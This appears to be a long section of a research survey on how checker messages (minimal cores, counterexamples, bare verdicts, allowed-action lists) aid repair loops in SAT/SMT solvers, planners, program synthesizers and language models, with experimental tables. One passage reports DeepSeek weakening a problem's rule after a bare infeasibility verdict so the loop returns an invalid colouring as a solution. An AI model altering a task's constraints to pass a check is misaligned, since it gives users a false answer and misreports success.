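Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, studied how the type of counterexample and the amount of memory affect what a learner can identify when the set of possible programs is infinite. In their analysis, a learner that receives minimal counterexamples, which resemble shorter error reports, can identify exactly the same classes of programs as one that receives arbitrary counterexamples, whether its memory is limited or unlimited. The result covers what a learner can eventually find but not how fast, so it is no argument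 against minimal cores, which are useful because they save work.

Restricting the verifier to counterexamples no larger than the correct examples already seen makes a learner with unlimited memory strictly weaker, but it lets a learner with limited memory identify some classes of programs that it otherwise could not. A form of message that suits a solver with a large clause database therefore may not suit a generator with bounded storage, such as a model with a fixed context length. For finite classes, Jha and Seshia also show that the number of counterexamples needed is at least the teaching dimension, which is the smallest number of examples with which a helpful teacher can single out any target in the class.

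*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest theory to a model that reads written feedback. Its learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a message in words, but never sees the action's numerical score. The learner considers hypotheses about how the task works and discards those that don't fit the messages. In one example, the hidden solution has L steps with S possibilities for each step. The table gives the order of magnitude of the paper's measure of difficulty and its value for L = 5 and S = 10, ignoring constant factors.

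| Message after a wrong attempt | Difficulty | L = 5, S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| only whether all steps are correct | S^L | 100,000 |
| position of the first wrong step | S × L | 50 |
| correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| the complete solution | constant | 1 |

Locating the first error turns an exponential problem into a linear one, because the learner can then solve one step at a time. A correction also removes the search within each step. A small explanation in DPLL(T) has the same kind of benefit, but here the benefit depends on the steps having a fixed order and a single right answer each. A conflict set like {p, q, r} is less helpful because it doesn't show which member has to change.

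Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee about the regret of an algorithm called HELiX. Regret is the total score that the learner loses compared with choosing the best action every time. Over T rounds, the regret of HELiX grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers. It also assumes that the learner can work out how well each action would score under each hypothesis, and can test whether a hypothesis fits a message. Finally, the feedback must be unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

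A repair loop that only puts all earlier messages into the prompt and asks for another attempt is a different algorithm from HELiX. Xu and colleagues compare it to picking one hypothesis that fits the past and acting on it without exploring alternatives, and they conjecture that this has no general guarantee. HELiX considers all hypotheses that remain plausible. If one action is best under every one of them, it takes that action, and otherwise it tries the action with the highest score under any of them. In the practical version, a language model writes several hypotheses, suggests an action for each and scores every combination. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, this earned more reward than ordinary step-by-step prompting in Battleship and Minesweeper. The theorem doesn't directly cover the practical version, because it uses a small sample of hypotheses and relies on the model's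 own scores.

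## Explanations of infeasibility in earlier planners and program synthesizers

Researchers used the solver's division of labour to build plans and programs long before language models could write either. Plans and programs aren't already lists of literals, so the designers had to decide which choices to treat as literals, what the checker should determine about them, and how many other candidates one explanation should exclude. The generator in all of these systems is a conventional program that follows the explanations it receives. The experiments therefore measure how much explanations help when the generator follows them, which a language model may not do.

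### Resource limits as linear constraints

Wolfman and Weld (1999), in *The LPSAT Engine & its Application to Resource Planning*, planned deliveries by trucks and aeroplanes with limited fuel. Their solver, LPSAT, combines a SAT solver with a linear programming solver, which finds numbers that satisfy linear equations and inequalities. A SAT solver alone handles fuel poorly because it must represent every quantity with Boolean variables.

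In LPSAT, a Boolean variable can trigger a linear constraint. The constraint applies when the variable is true, and nothing applies when it is false. An ordinary DPLL(T) literal is stricter, since if "load ≤ 30" is false, the load must exceed 30. The paper's example is a small truck with four triggers:

- MaxLoad: load ≤ 30
- MaxFuel: fuel ≤ 15
- MinFuel: fuel ≥ 7 + load/2
- AllLoaded: load = 45

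The first two variables describe the truck and are always true. Moving the truck requires MinFuel, and a trip that delivers everything requires AllLoaded. The SAT solver can make all four true, but the linear-programming solver rejects the combination because a load of 45 needs at least 29.5 units of fuel and the tank holds 15. The explanation is {MaxFuel, MinFuel, AllLoaded}, and LPSAT stores its negation as a learned clause.

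This explanation is a by-product of the check. When a new constraint arrives, the linear-programming solver allows the solution to miss it by some amount, then minimizes that error. If the error can't reach zero, the equation for the remaining error contains a marker for each constraint that keeps it from shrinking further. Those constraints and the new one together form a minimal core.

A compiler translates the planning problem into this form and creates separate variables for each time step. A learned clause therefore covers only the steps whose variables it contains. If the same truck could be overloaded at a later step, LPSAT would have to find that conflict again.

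Wolfman and Weld compared three versions of the solver on eight delivery problems, with 20 runs per problem and a limit of one hour. The first version, without learning or backjumping, soon ran out of time as the problems grew. The second version, which returned all active constraints as the explanation, was faster and solved larger problems. The third returned minimal cores and exceeded the hour only on the hardest problem. They report a speedup of four orders of magnitude from minimal cores, but the baseline had neither learning nor backjumping, so minimality accounts for only part of the speedup. The times also exclude compilation, which could take twenty minutes for one problem.

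### How to compute a minimal core

Many checkers only accept or reject a candidate and don't produce an equation that explains a rejection. Deletion filtering finds a minimal core with any such checker. It removes one constraint at a time and checks the rest. If the rest is still infeasible, the constraint stays out because there is a conflict without it. Otherwise, it goes back in. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) uses deletion filtering to show a language model which of its own constraints conflict.

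For the truck, with load and fuel at least zero throughout, the algorithm runs as follows.

| Constraint removed | Constraints left | Result of the check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLoad | MaxFuel, MinFuel, AllLoaded | infeasible: fuel must be at least 29.5 and at most 15 | leave out MaxLoad |
| MaxFuel | MinFuel, AllLoaded | feasible: load 45, fuel 30 | put back MaxFuel |
| MinFuel | MaxFuel, AllLoaded | feasible: load 45, fuel 15 | put back MinFuel |
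| AllLoaded | MaxFuel, MinFuel | feasible: load 0, fuel 7 | put back AllLoaded |

The result is the core that LPSAT found. One pass is enough because a restored constraint can't become unnecessary later. If the set was feasible without it, every subset without it is feasible too.

If the algorithm removes MaxFuel first, it finds a different core. The remaining constraints are still infeasible because the truck can't carry 45 units when its limit is 30, so MaxFuel stays out. MinFuel stays out for the same reason, which leaves the core {MaxLoad, AllLoaded}. Someone who received only the earlier core might fit a larger fuel tank, but the plan would still fail because of the load limit. Carrying less on each trip could resolve both conflicts. One minimal core therefore gives the generator one reason for the failure, and there may be others.

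Deletion filtering needs one check per constraint, which is slow for a long plan with a small core. QuickXplain (Junker, 2004) reduces the number of checks by working with groups of constraints. It splits the list in half and checks the first half alone. If that half is infeasible, the algorithm discards the second half. Otherwise, the conflict needs at least one constraint from the second half. The algorithm keeps the first half in place while it searches the second for the constraints that the conflict needs, then keeps only those in place while it searches the first half. It splits each half in the same way until single constraints remain.

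For n constraints and a core of size k, QuickXplain needs at most about 2k × log₂(n/k) + 2k checks. With 1,000 constraints and a core of three, that is about 56 checks, compared with 1,000 for deletion filtering. At three seconds per check, QuickXplain takes about three minutes instead of 50. It can be slower than deletion filtering when the core contains most of the constraints, and for the truck it might need eight checks instead of four. QuickXplain also lets the user rank the constraints by importance, and it uses the ranking to choose which core to return when there are several.

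### Blocked paths as constraints on a robot's plan

A robot's plan can fail for geometric reasons that its list of actions doesn't show. In task and motion planning, a task planner chooses actions such as "open door 1" and "move to the exit", and a motion planner looks for a collision-free path for each movement. Some later systems use a language model as the task planner. *A Meta-Engine Framework for Interleaved Task and Motion Planning Using Topological Refinements* (Tosello, Valentini and Micheli, 2024) presents a planner called TAMPEST, in which an SMT solver chooses the actions and the motion planner explains its failures to the solver.

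The motion planner explores the room by trying random positions that it can reach from the start. If it finds no path before its time limit, TAMPEST draws the smallest convex region around the points the planner reached. TAMPEST treats as unreachable every location of interest that doesn't fit inside this region, and records which movable obstacles the planner hit. The explanation is that the robot can't get from this starting point to any of these locations while these obstacles stay where they are.

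The SMT solver receives this as a constraint on every time step of the plan, so it doesn't have to rediscover the blocked route later, as LPSAT might. When the robot faces two closed doors in a row, the first failure involves only the nearer door. The solver adds an action to open that door, and the next failure involves the second.

The researchers tested TAMPEST on 819 problems in four domains, with a 30-minute limit for each. In the comparison version, the motion planner reported only the failed movement and the positions of all obstacles, without analyzing which other locations were unreachable or which obstacles mattered.

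| Domain | Problems | Solved with failed movement only | Solved with full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | 24 | 17 | 24 |
| Maze | 220 | 126 | 164 |
| Delivery | 525 | 415 | 422 |
| Rovers | 50 | 12 | 14 |

Tosello and colleagues report that explanations helped their planners solve roughly 30 percent more problems. The overall gain for TAMPEST was smaller, from 570 to 624 problems, or about 9 percent. The gain is largest in Doors and Maze, where one closed door can cut off many locations. In Delivery, explanations made almost no difference. With a different task planner, ENHSP, the number of solved Delivery problems was 287 both with and without them. Explanations help most in domains where the planner would otherwise make many mistakes with the same cause.

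### From counterexamples to program skeletons

In program synthesis, a verifier that rejects a program usually returns a counterexample, which can exclude very little. *Counterexample Guided Inductive Synthesis Modulo Theories*, by Abate, David and colleagues (2018), illustrates this with a function that must be negative for every whole number x below 334455 and zero otherwise. Suppose the synthesizer knows that the program has the form "if x < c, return −1, otherwise return 0" and only needs to find c. In CEGIS, it might first try c = 0, for which the verifier returns the counterexample x = 0. It then tries c = 1 and receives x = 1. If this continues, the synthesizer tries 334,455 wrong programs before it reaches the right one, despite the convergence guarantee for CEGIS.

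The counterexample x = 334454 would have ended this search at once, because it must also give a negative result and so excludes every c that is too small. The verifier had no basis for selecting it over x = 0, since either input shows that the first program is wrong.

A counterexample is a single input, and the synthesizer has to work out which other programs would fail on it. An explanation directly identifies a group of programs to avoid because it refers to parts of the candidate. To produce one, the checker needs to know how those parts behave, whereas it can sometimes find a counterexample just by running the program.

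Abate and colleagues modelled their method, CEGIS(T), on DPLL(T). They point out that the first SMT solvers had the same weakness as CEGIS, because the theory solver rejected one complete assignment at a time. CEGIS(T) replaces the constants in a failed program with unknowns to form a skeleton. A theory solver then looks for values that make the skeleton correct for every input. If there are none, the synthesizer excludes the skeleton, and so excludes every program that differs from the failed one only in its constants.

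In the example, the first candidate always returns 0. Its skeleton is "return a constant", and no constant is both negative and zero, so the theory solver rejects the whole skeleton. The second candidate is "if x < 100, return −3, otherwise return 1". Its skeleton is right but its constants are wrong, so the theory solver replaces them with 334455, −1 and 0, and no third candidate is needed. A theory solver in DPLL(T) only checks an assignment and explains conflicts, while this one can also repair the candidate.

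CEGIS(T) with an SMT solver as its theory solver solved 56 of 80 problems within ten minutes each, compared with 35 for plain CEGIS. The tests left out the templates that normally give synthesizers the necessary constants. Most of the gain came from the 48 problems about program invariants, where the number solved rose from 16 to 33. A version that used Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a classical method for removing variables from linear inequalities, solved 33 of the 80 problems, two fewer than plain CEGIS. That version can generalise from a failure only when the specification uses linear arithmetic. The architecture therefore improved the results only when the theory solver could handle enough of the problems.

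CVC4, an SMT solver with its own synthesis method, solved 30 problems. It averaged 1.3 seconds on those it solved, compared with 34 for CEGIS(T), and it solved all seven problems that required long programs with many comparisons, while CEGIS(T) solved three of them. Abate and colleagues caution that CVC4's developers may not have tested it for this use and that the results may not extend to other problems or theories.

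### One failed program that excludes 63 others

*Program Synthesis using Conflict-Driven Learning* (Feng, Martins and colleagues, 2017) describes Neo, a synthesizer that excludes programs that contain different functions but fail for the same reason. Neo builds a program as a tree and fills one position at a time. A literal is a choice such as "position 1 contains the function *take*". The checker receives the unfinished program and decides whether any way of completing it could work.

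In one example, Neo has to write a program that adds the two highest scores in a list. For the scores 49, 62, 82, 54 and 76, the answer is 158. Neo has started a program that filters the list, takes some entries from the result and returns the first of them, but it hasn't yet chosen the filter condition or the number of entries. It has a short specification of each function, which describes properties such as the length and maximum of the output. Filtering a list or taking part of it can't raise the maximum, and the first entry can't exceed the maximum. However Neo fills the gaps, the result will be at most 82, so the SMT solver rejects the unfinished program.

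The minimal core contains only the statements about the maximum, not those about the length of the list. Neo then looks for other functions whose specifications imply the same statements. Replacing *take* with *filter*, *sort* or *reverse* would still give a result that is too small. With four interchangeable functions at each of three positions, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 such programs, and one learned clause excludes all of them.

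Neo's generator includes a statistical model that ranks the possible functions by how promising they look. This is either a simple model of which functions tend to occur together or a neural network that also takes the desired inputs and outputs into account. Neo then chooses the highest-ranked function for which it finds no conflict with the learned clauses. A program outside the model enforces the explanations, so the model doesn't need to account for them.

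The researchers compared Neo with a version whose checker only accepted or rejected each unfinished program, without explanations. Both versions used the same statistical models and had five minutes per task. Explanations raised the share of solved tasks from 70 to 90 percent on 50 tasks that required rearranging data tables, and from 56 to 71 percent on 100 randomly generated list-processing tasks. The researchers then gave the reduced version up to an hour on the 25 tasks that only full Neo had solved. On average, full Neo was 5.5 times as fast on the table tasks in this group and 4 times as fast on the list tasks.

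Neo also outperformed two specialised synthesizers. Morpheus solved 64 percent of the table tasks, and a reimplementation of DeepCoder solved 32 percent of the list tasks. But Neo's reduced version also beat both, so explanations account for only part of Neo's lead. Comparing the two versions of Neo gives better evidence that explanations help, because the versions differ in little else.

### When a failure doesn't justify an explanation

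A linear-programming solver's rejection proves that a plan is infeasible, but a motion planner can run out of time even when a path exists. If the task planner permanently excludes a movement after such a timeout, it may lose the only solution. TAMPEST also excludes similar movements, which makes the possible error larger. A location outside the region that the motion planner explored may be reachable through a narrow passage that the random search missed.

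The planner in *Incremental Task and Motion Planning* (Dantam, Kingston and colleagues, 2016) makes its explanations temporary. It adds each failure to an SMT solver as a constraint, so that the solver chooses a different plan. When it runs out of plans of the current length, it removes these constraints, allows longer plans and gives the motion planner more time. It can then retry the failed movements. TAMPEST similarly drops its explanations and doubles the time limit after an unsuccessful round.

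Dantam and colleagues prove that the basic version of their planner is probabilistically complete, meaning that if a solution exists, the probability of finding it approaches 1 as the planner keeps running. The guarantee doesn't cover infeasible tasks. Neither planner can conclude that a task is impossible, because a longer search might still find a solution.

Even temporary explanations can save a lot of work. The basic version of Dantam and colleagues' planner excludes only the exact plan that failed. An extended version excludes the failed action at any step where the robot is in the same situation, and also reuses paths it has already found. In simulations where a robot arm could grasp objects from only one side, which made many movements impossible, the extended version cut motion-planning time by a factor of 4.75 on average.

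This extension describes a situation by where the objects are, without the exact position of the robot's arm. If the robot blocks its own way with an object, the arm may be stuck on one side of the workspace, while another sequence of movements would have left it on the other. An action that fails from the first position might succeed from the second. Dantam and colleagues therefore claim completeness for the extended version only under the further assumption that the robot can move between all the positions that count as the same situation.

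A proof can also mislead when the checker has a wrong description of the task. In Neo's example, the specification of *take* requires the output to be strictly shorter than the input, but in many programming languages, *take* returns the whole list when asked for three items from a three-item list. With such a function, Neo could exclude a correct program and give an explanation that follows from the false specification. Feng and colleagues' proof that Neo excludes no correct program assumes that the specifications are true, though they may be incomplete. If a specification leaves out properties, Neo excludes fewer programs, and it can catch the remaining mistakes by running the finished program on the examples.

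A counterexample carries less of this risk, because anyone can run the program on that input and confirm the failure. Jha and Seshia note that some versions of CEGIS use a checker that can find counterexamples but can't certify that none exist. Its rejections are reliable, but a program it doesn't reject may still be wrong. A motion planner has the opposite limitation, because a path it finds shows that the movement is possible, but a timeout doesn't show that it is impossible.

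### Corrective feedback loops

Ganesh and colleagues call the general pattern behind many of these methods a corrective feedback loop. One process produces an approximate answer, a second checks it and returns a correction, and the two repeat this until the answer is good enough. In a SAT solver, the approximate answer is a partial assignment, and the correction is a proof of why it fails. In CEGIS, the correction is a counterexample. The researchers also include reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward. They describe the pattern informally and acknowledge important differences between its instances.

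The comparison let researchers treat a SAT solver's choice of its next decision as a reinforcement-learning problem, with feedback from the solver's conflict analysis. But a reward is a much weaker correction than a learned clause. It rates what the agent did, usually without identifying the cause of a failure, and only changes how likely the agent is to do it again.

The pattern is also too broad to predict how well a system will work. Plain CEGIS and CEGIS(T) both fit it, as do the two versions of Neo. Yet their results differ considerably because their checkers return different information. A language model in a repair loop also fits the pattern, whether the checker returns a minimal core or only a request to try again, and whether or not the model uses the message.

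## Experiments that change only what the checker tells the model

To find out whether a language model uses a checker's message, researchers change only the message and keep the model, the tasks and the number of attempts the same. The shortest message is a bare verdict that the candidate is wrong. Longer messages add the location of the fault, a minimal core, a counterexample, or alternatives, which are the choices the checker would allow at the point of failure. In some studies from 2023 to 2026, a longer message more than doubled the success rate, while in others it made no clear difference or did no better than letting the model start afresh. The largest gains came from messages that contained a usable correction, but few studies compared these messages with fresh attempts that used the same amount of computation.

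### Early experiments with GPT-4

The first careful comparisons suggested that the content of the checker's message hardly matters. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, where each node of a network gets one of a few colours and connected nodes must differ. GPT-4 correctly coloured 16 of 100 random graphs with 10 to 17 nodes at the first attempt. A short program checked each colouring, and if it was wrong, GPT-4 could try again up to 15 times. One version of the program's message reported only that the colouring was wrong, another named one pair of connected nodes with the same colour, and a third named all such pairs. Success rose to nearly 40 percent with each version, with no significant difference between them.

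The success rate was again 40 percent when GPT-4 gave fifteen independent answers without any feedback and the checker picked out a correct colouring if there was one. GPT-4 was also asked to criticise its own colourings. Its criticisms were mostly false and often cited pairs of nodes that weren't connected. A correct colouring still turned up at some point in 40 of the 100 conversations, but GPT-4 recognised none of them. Only one counted as a success, because it happened to be the last attempt. The external checker therefore helped mainly by ending the attempts once a colouring was correct.

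Each pair of clashing nodes is a minimal core in DPLL(T) terms, since "node 1 is red" and "node 7 is red" can't both hold if the nodes are connected. A Boolean search benefits from such a core because the search has no access to the theory. GPT-4's prompt already contained the rule and the list of connections, so the message added no constraint and only pointed out a violation. The message also didn't specify which of the two nodes to recolour, or which colour to use.

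*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the comparison to the 24 game and to planning problems with stacks of blocks. Repeatedly sending GPT-4 the original prompt, without its earlier attempts, kept most of the gains as long as a sound checker decided when to stop. Both studies used only one model, now old, and a test with 100 graphs could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points. They still set a standard for later work, which is that a repair loop has to beat repeated guessing before anyone can credit its messages.

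### A minimal core for infeasible problems

Sarkar's experiment from August 2026 is the most direct test of a minimal core. The language model translates a problem from ordinary language into rules, and the solver clingo, rather than the model, searches for a solution that obeys them. If clingo finds the rules contradictory, the model may have mistranslated a solvable problem, or the problem may have no solution.

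In one version of the loop, the model then received only the message that clingo had found no solution. In the other, it received a minimal core of its own constraints. Both versions allowed up to three repairs. The benchmark had 77 problems, such as colouring, seating and duty scheduling, and 14 of them were infeasible. The table shows how many of those 14 each model still produced a "solution" for.

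| Model | Asked directly, without a solver | Loop with bare verdict | Loop with minimal core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 11 | 1 |

One of the infeasible problems has four nodes, all connected to each other, and only three colours. DeepSeek translated it correctly, and clingo reported that there was no solution. When the model was told only this verdict, it weakened the rule that connected nodes must have different colours. Clingo then found a colouring in which two connected nodes, n3 and n4, had the same colour, and the loop returned it as the answer. In the other version, the message named this rule as the source of the conflict. The model did not change it, and after the last attempt the loop correctly reported that the problem was infeasible.

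Clingo made no mistake in either case. In the first, DeepSeek treated the contradiction as an error to remove, so Clingo solved a different problem from the one in the text. This can't happen in a DPLL(T) engine because it never weakens the original clauses.

The bare-verdict loop seems to have caused the harm. DeepSeek invented no solutions when asked directly, so it had no general tendency to invent them on these problems. Poor initial translations probably weren't the cause either, because the version with minimal cores began with the same translation task and ended with only one invented solution. The difference between 11 invented solutions and 1 is also too large to plausibly be chance, even with 14 problems.

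It is less clear that the core made the difference. The message with the core also advised the model to correct a constraint that misrepresented the problem, but to leave the rules unchanged if the problem itself was infeasible. The bare verdict came without this advice. In the four-node example, the core was a single rule that covered all connections. A colouring problem needs only one such rule, so naming it gave the model little help in finding a fault. The core also didn't identify the four nodes that made three colours insufficient. The advice may have mattered more than the core, and adding the same advice to the bare verdict would have tested this.

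With Gemma, the loop handled 68 of the 77 problems correctly when the message was the bare verdict and 69 when it was the core. All of Gemma's initial failures were in duty scheduling, where it had trouble writing rules that count how many workers are present. It did better without the solver, getting 76 problems right when it reasoned step by step in words. Sarkar describes DeepSeek as the weaker model, referring to how the two behaved as translators in the loop, but DeepSeek was more reliable than Gemma on infeasible problems when asked directly.

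### A counterexample that may give away the answer

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) reports the highest final accuracy of any of these experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation under its requirements. For example, if the dialysis fluid reaches 43°C during start-up, the machine has to disconnect the filter from the fluid, switch to bypass mode and sound an alarm. The model answered by marking each possible action as true or false. An SMT solver then checked whether the answer followed from the requirements, and the model had up to five chances to repair a rejected answer.

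| Message after a rejected answer | Correct at first (%) | Correct in the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 49.2 | 55.4 |
| the answer was rejected | 53.8 | 58.5 |
| the violated requirements | 46.2 | 80.0 |
| the violated requirements and a counterexample | 46.2 | 98.5 |

The prompt included the relevant requirements from the start, so the third message only identified the ones that the answer had violated. This alone raised the final accuracy to 80 percent. The counterexample then helped the model repair 12 more answers.

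A counterexample in this experiment is a state of the machine that fits the situation and obeys every requirement but contradicts the model's answer. Suppose the model marks the alarm as false when the requirements demand that it be on. The alarm is on in every permitted state, including the counterexample, so the message lists it among the points where the counterexample conflicts with the answer. To repair this mistake, the model only has to change "false" to "true".

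When a choice has only two options, locating an error is enough to correct it, so the distinction that Xu and colleagues draw between the two disappears. A short program that reversed every field on the list might have repaired many of the answers without a language model, but Hall and Eiers didn't include that comparison. The solver could also work out the required actions itself by testing whether each one follows from the requirements. The increase from 80 to 98.5 percent therefore shows that the model can apply an explicit correction, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can diagnose a fault from an example.

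The condition without feedback was also a poor test of fresh attempts. The model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, was zero, and each call started from the same prompt. Five more tries under these conditions mostly reproduce the first answer, and they repaired only four questions. Even so, first-attempt accuracy varied between 46 and 54 percent across conditions with identical prompts, so the gap between 55.4 and 58.5 percent is probably noise. The gaps between the later conditions are far too large to dismiss as noise.

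### Lists of allowed actions

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tried to separate the value of knowing where a plan failed from the value of knowing what would have worked. They generated 50 small text adventure games, each with three rooms, four objects and a two-step goal. A model wrote a plan of at most four commands, and the game rejected the plan if any command was impossible when its turn came. The model had up to four calls in total to find a winning plan. The table gives the number of games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, two fairly small models from 2024.

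| Message after a rejected plan | Qwen, first call | Qwen, final | Llama, first call | Llama, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original error message | 8 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| failed step and rejected command | 11 | 18 | 8 | 9 |
| the same plus allowed commands, in prose | 9 | 35 | 6 | 29 |
| the same plus allowed commands, in labelled fields | 9 | 36 | 7 | 29 |

Naming the failed step barely helped. After the first call, Qwen won seven more games with the message naming the failed step and six more with the original error, while Llama won one and two more, respectively. When the message listed the allowed commands, Qwen won 26 or 27 more games and Llama won 22 or 23 more. It didn't matter whether the list was in prose or in labelled fields.

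The comparison is slightly biased against location, though, because the original error message already gave the number of the failed command and every retry included the rejected plan. The second message therefore repeated information the model could already find. The experiment shows that a more explicit location adds nothing, but it doesn't compare location with a true bare verdict.

In one game, Qwen's plan was "go east", "open chest", "take spork". The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The longer message listed 12 commands the game would accept at that point, including "take spork from type 4 chest". Qwen's next plan was to go east, examine the chest and take the spork from it, and this plan won the game. The list supplied both a suitable action and the exact wording the game required.

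Such a list resembles theory propagation more than a conflict explanation. A conflict explanation for this failure would be that nobody can open a chest that is already open. That would rule out one mistake, but the model would still have to choose a replacement, which might fail for another reason. The list shows what the game permits after "go east", much as propagation in the scheduling problem derives that r must be false once p and q hold. The list is valid only while that first command stays in the plan, just as a propagated literal holds only until the engine undoes the decisions that led to it.

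This loop differs from theory propagation in two ways. It sent the list only after a failure, whereas a theory solver propagates before the engine makes the wrong choice. Ray and Goyal also cut the list off after 12 commands, so a missing command wasn't necessarily forbidden, whereas a propagated literal always follows from the theory.

Allowed commands don't necessarily lead to the goal. With the list in prose, Qwen still lost 15 games. Only two of them ended with an impossible command, and in the other 13 its last plan was possible but didn't win. The list probably works so well partly because the games are short, and one of a dozen commands may be all that is missing. In a longer task, most of the allowed actions might not bring the model closer to the goal.

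Extra calls didn't make up for the missing information. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen won four with the original error message whether it had four, six or eight calls. With the labelled list, its wins rose from 11 to 12 as the number of calls increased. Llama stayed at two wins with the original message and went from 9 to 11 with the list. In these runs, the models always produced their most likely output, which encourages repetition. In a further test with some randomness, Qwen won 5 or 6 of 20 games with the original message and 14 to 16 with the labelled list. The study didn't test fresh attempts without the history of failures.

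### Pass-or-fail signals and checkers that make mistakes

When the model already has the rules, a bare pass-or-fail verdict can produce most of the improvement that detailed feedback does. *GraphInstruct* (Wei, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to construct networks that satisfy written instructions, such as a connected network with 15 nodes and 22 links. One experiment varied the message sent to GPT-4o-mini, with a limit of three rounds, and scored the results from 0 to 1. A pass-or-fail signal raised the average score by 0.046, which is 75 percent of the 0.061 gain from details about the violated constraints. Three retries without checking left the score practically unchanged.

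Some or all of the 0.046 may come from selection, as in the experiments with GPT-4, rather than from anything the model learned from the word "wrong". A loop with a pass-or-fail signal stops as soon as a draft passes, whereas retrying without a checker gives no way to tell when a draft is good. A comparison with fresh attempts that stop when the checker accepts one would have separated the two effects.

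More rounds helped only up to about five. On instructions for realistic social, citation or molecular networks, the score stayed between 0.750 and 0.754 for every combination of round limit and message. Models in the main evaluation already met most of the constraints the checker could test on such instructions. They were weakest on the text labels, which the checker's feedback did not cover. Ray and Goyal found the same limit on 15 programming tasks. Qwen's first program passed the one visible test every time, so the loop never sent a message, and one program that failed the hidden tests stayed wrong.

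Detailed messages worked much better than bare verdicts in a study of furnished rooms. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) had a language model write up to 50 small checking programs for each room description, then combined the programs' votes. A detailed message could list specific faults, such as music stands facing away from the chairs. The researchers produced 25 rooms for each of five descriptions, with up to ten rounds per room, and a person judged the results. Detailed messages raised the share of rooms that matched the description from 65.6 to 89.6 percent and cut the average number of rounds from 6.37 to 2.21.

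A person judged the final rooms, so this gain can't come merely from satisfying a faulty checker. But the checker did make mistakes. For one description, the evaluator accepted more rooms with the bare verdict, 100 percent compared with 84 percent. The loop averaged 10.0 rounds there, which was the limit, so the checker evidently kept rejecting rooms that a person would accept. A detailed message from the same checker can steer the model towards satisfying a mistaken rule.

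*VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) found a similar problem with logic questions. The checker was GPT-4o with tools such as a symbolic solver, and its verdicts were right only 77 percent of the time. GPT-4o also wrote the answers, 75.3 percent of which were correct at first. When it edited its rejected answers, accuracy rose to 77.3 percent with a bare verdict, but fell to 74.7 percent when the message included a reason and to 74.3 percent when it also suggested a fix. False reasons are a likely cause of the drop, because they give the model something specific to change in a correct answer.

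The same messages helped when GPT-4o used them as warnings while writing a new answer from scratch. Accuracy rose from 76.0 percent with only the verdict to 77.6 percent with the reason and suggested fix. On mathematics questions, longer messages helped with both methods. These differences are small, but they suggest that the best message depends on both the checker's reliability and how the model uses its old answer.

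### Repairs that move the failure elsewhere

*Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough comparison between feedback and fresh attempts. In its railway puzzles, a model sees a picture of a board, adds pieces of track and submits a complete layout. A simulator then moves all the cars at once. Each car has to reach an engine in the right order without derailing or hitting another car. The main experiments used GPT-6.1 Terra, which was cheap enough to test three times in every condition on 180 puzzles.

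The model solved 22.8 percent of the puzzles on the first attempt. All versions of the loop started from the same first layouts and allowed five attempts in total.

| After a failed layout | Solved within five attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| fresh attempt, no history | 36.5 |
| bare verdict | 36.1 |
| type and location of the error | 35.4 |
| three states of the failed run, as text | 37.8 |
| three images of the failed run | 39.6 |

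Here, telling the model the location worked no better than giving it a true bare verdict, which supports the result from the text games. Images of the failed run improved results by 3.5 percentage points over the bare verdict (95 percent confidence interval 0.9 to 6.1). Showing more images didn't increase this gain.

Feedback also makes each attempt use more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because the model has to process the earlier layouts and messages. Li and colleagues therefore compared the methods at the same number of tokens. With 40,000 tokens per puzzle, fresh attempts solved 40.6 percent of the puzzles and attempts with images solved 39.1 percent. Feedback no longer had an advantage, though the difference is too small to show that either method is better.

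The model did react to the images. After 417 failed first layouts, its next layout removed the reported fault in 175 cases, compared with 70 for fresh attempts. Its changes were also closer to the failure. But only 43 of those 175 layouts solved the puzzle. The other 132 failed somewhere else; for example, a car that no longer left the rails might collide with another one.

The images show where a run failed, which may be far from the choice that made failure inevitable. An explanation in the DPLL(T) sense would list the pieces of track that can't all be part of a working layout, but none of the messages contained such a list. Terra's local repairs resemble the 1962 search procedure, which changed its latest decision even when the conflict had an earlier cause. It isn't known whether a list of conflicting pieces would have helped Terra find the choice that made failure inevitable.

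### When a model doesn't use correct feedback

A solver must satisfy every clause it learns, but a language model can repeat a mistake even after correct, detailed feedback. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models answered questions from nine collections, covering mathematics, science and general knowledge, with up to ten rounds of correction. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback with access to the correct answer and, for some collections, a complete solution. A filter removed the final answer from its messages.

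The detailed feedback was much better than a bare verdict. It raised Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy from about 47 to 73 percent on difficult mathematics problems from a 2024 competition, and from about 86 to 96.5 percent on graduate-level science questions. The feedback writer had access to the solution, so its messages could contain most of the steps towards the answer. An ordinary compiler or plan validator can rarely provide that much information.

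All the models nevertheless stopped improving before they reached the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues calculated for a model that used all the feedback. Even the best models remained 15 to 25 percentage points below this target on the competition problems and 3 to 8 points below on the science questions. The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the remaining errors of the two Claude versions on four collections. It attributed 63 to 100 percent of them to a failure to use clear and correct feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human reviewers agreed with it in 96 percent of the cases they checked.

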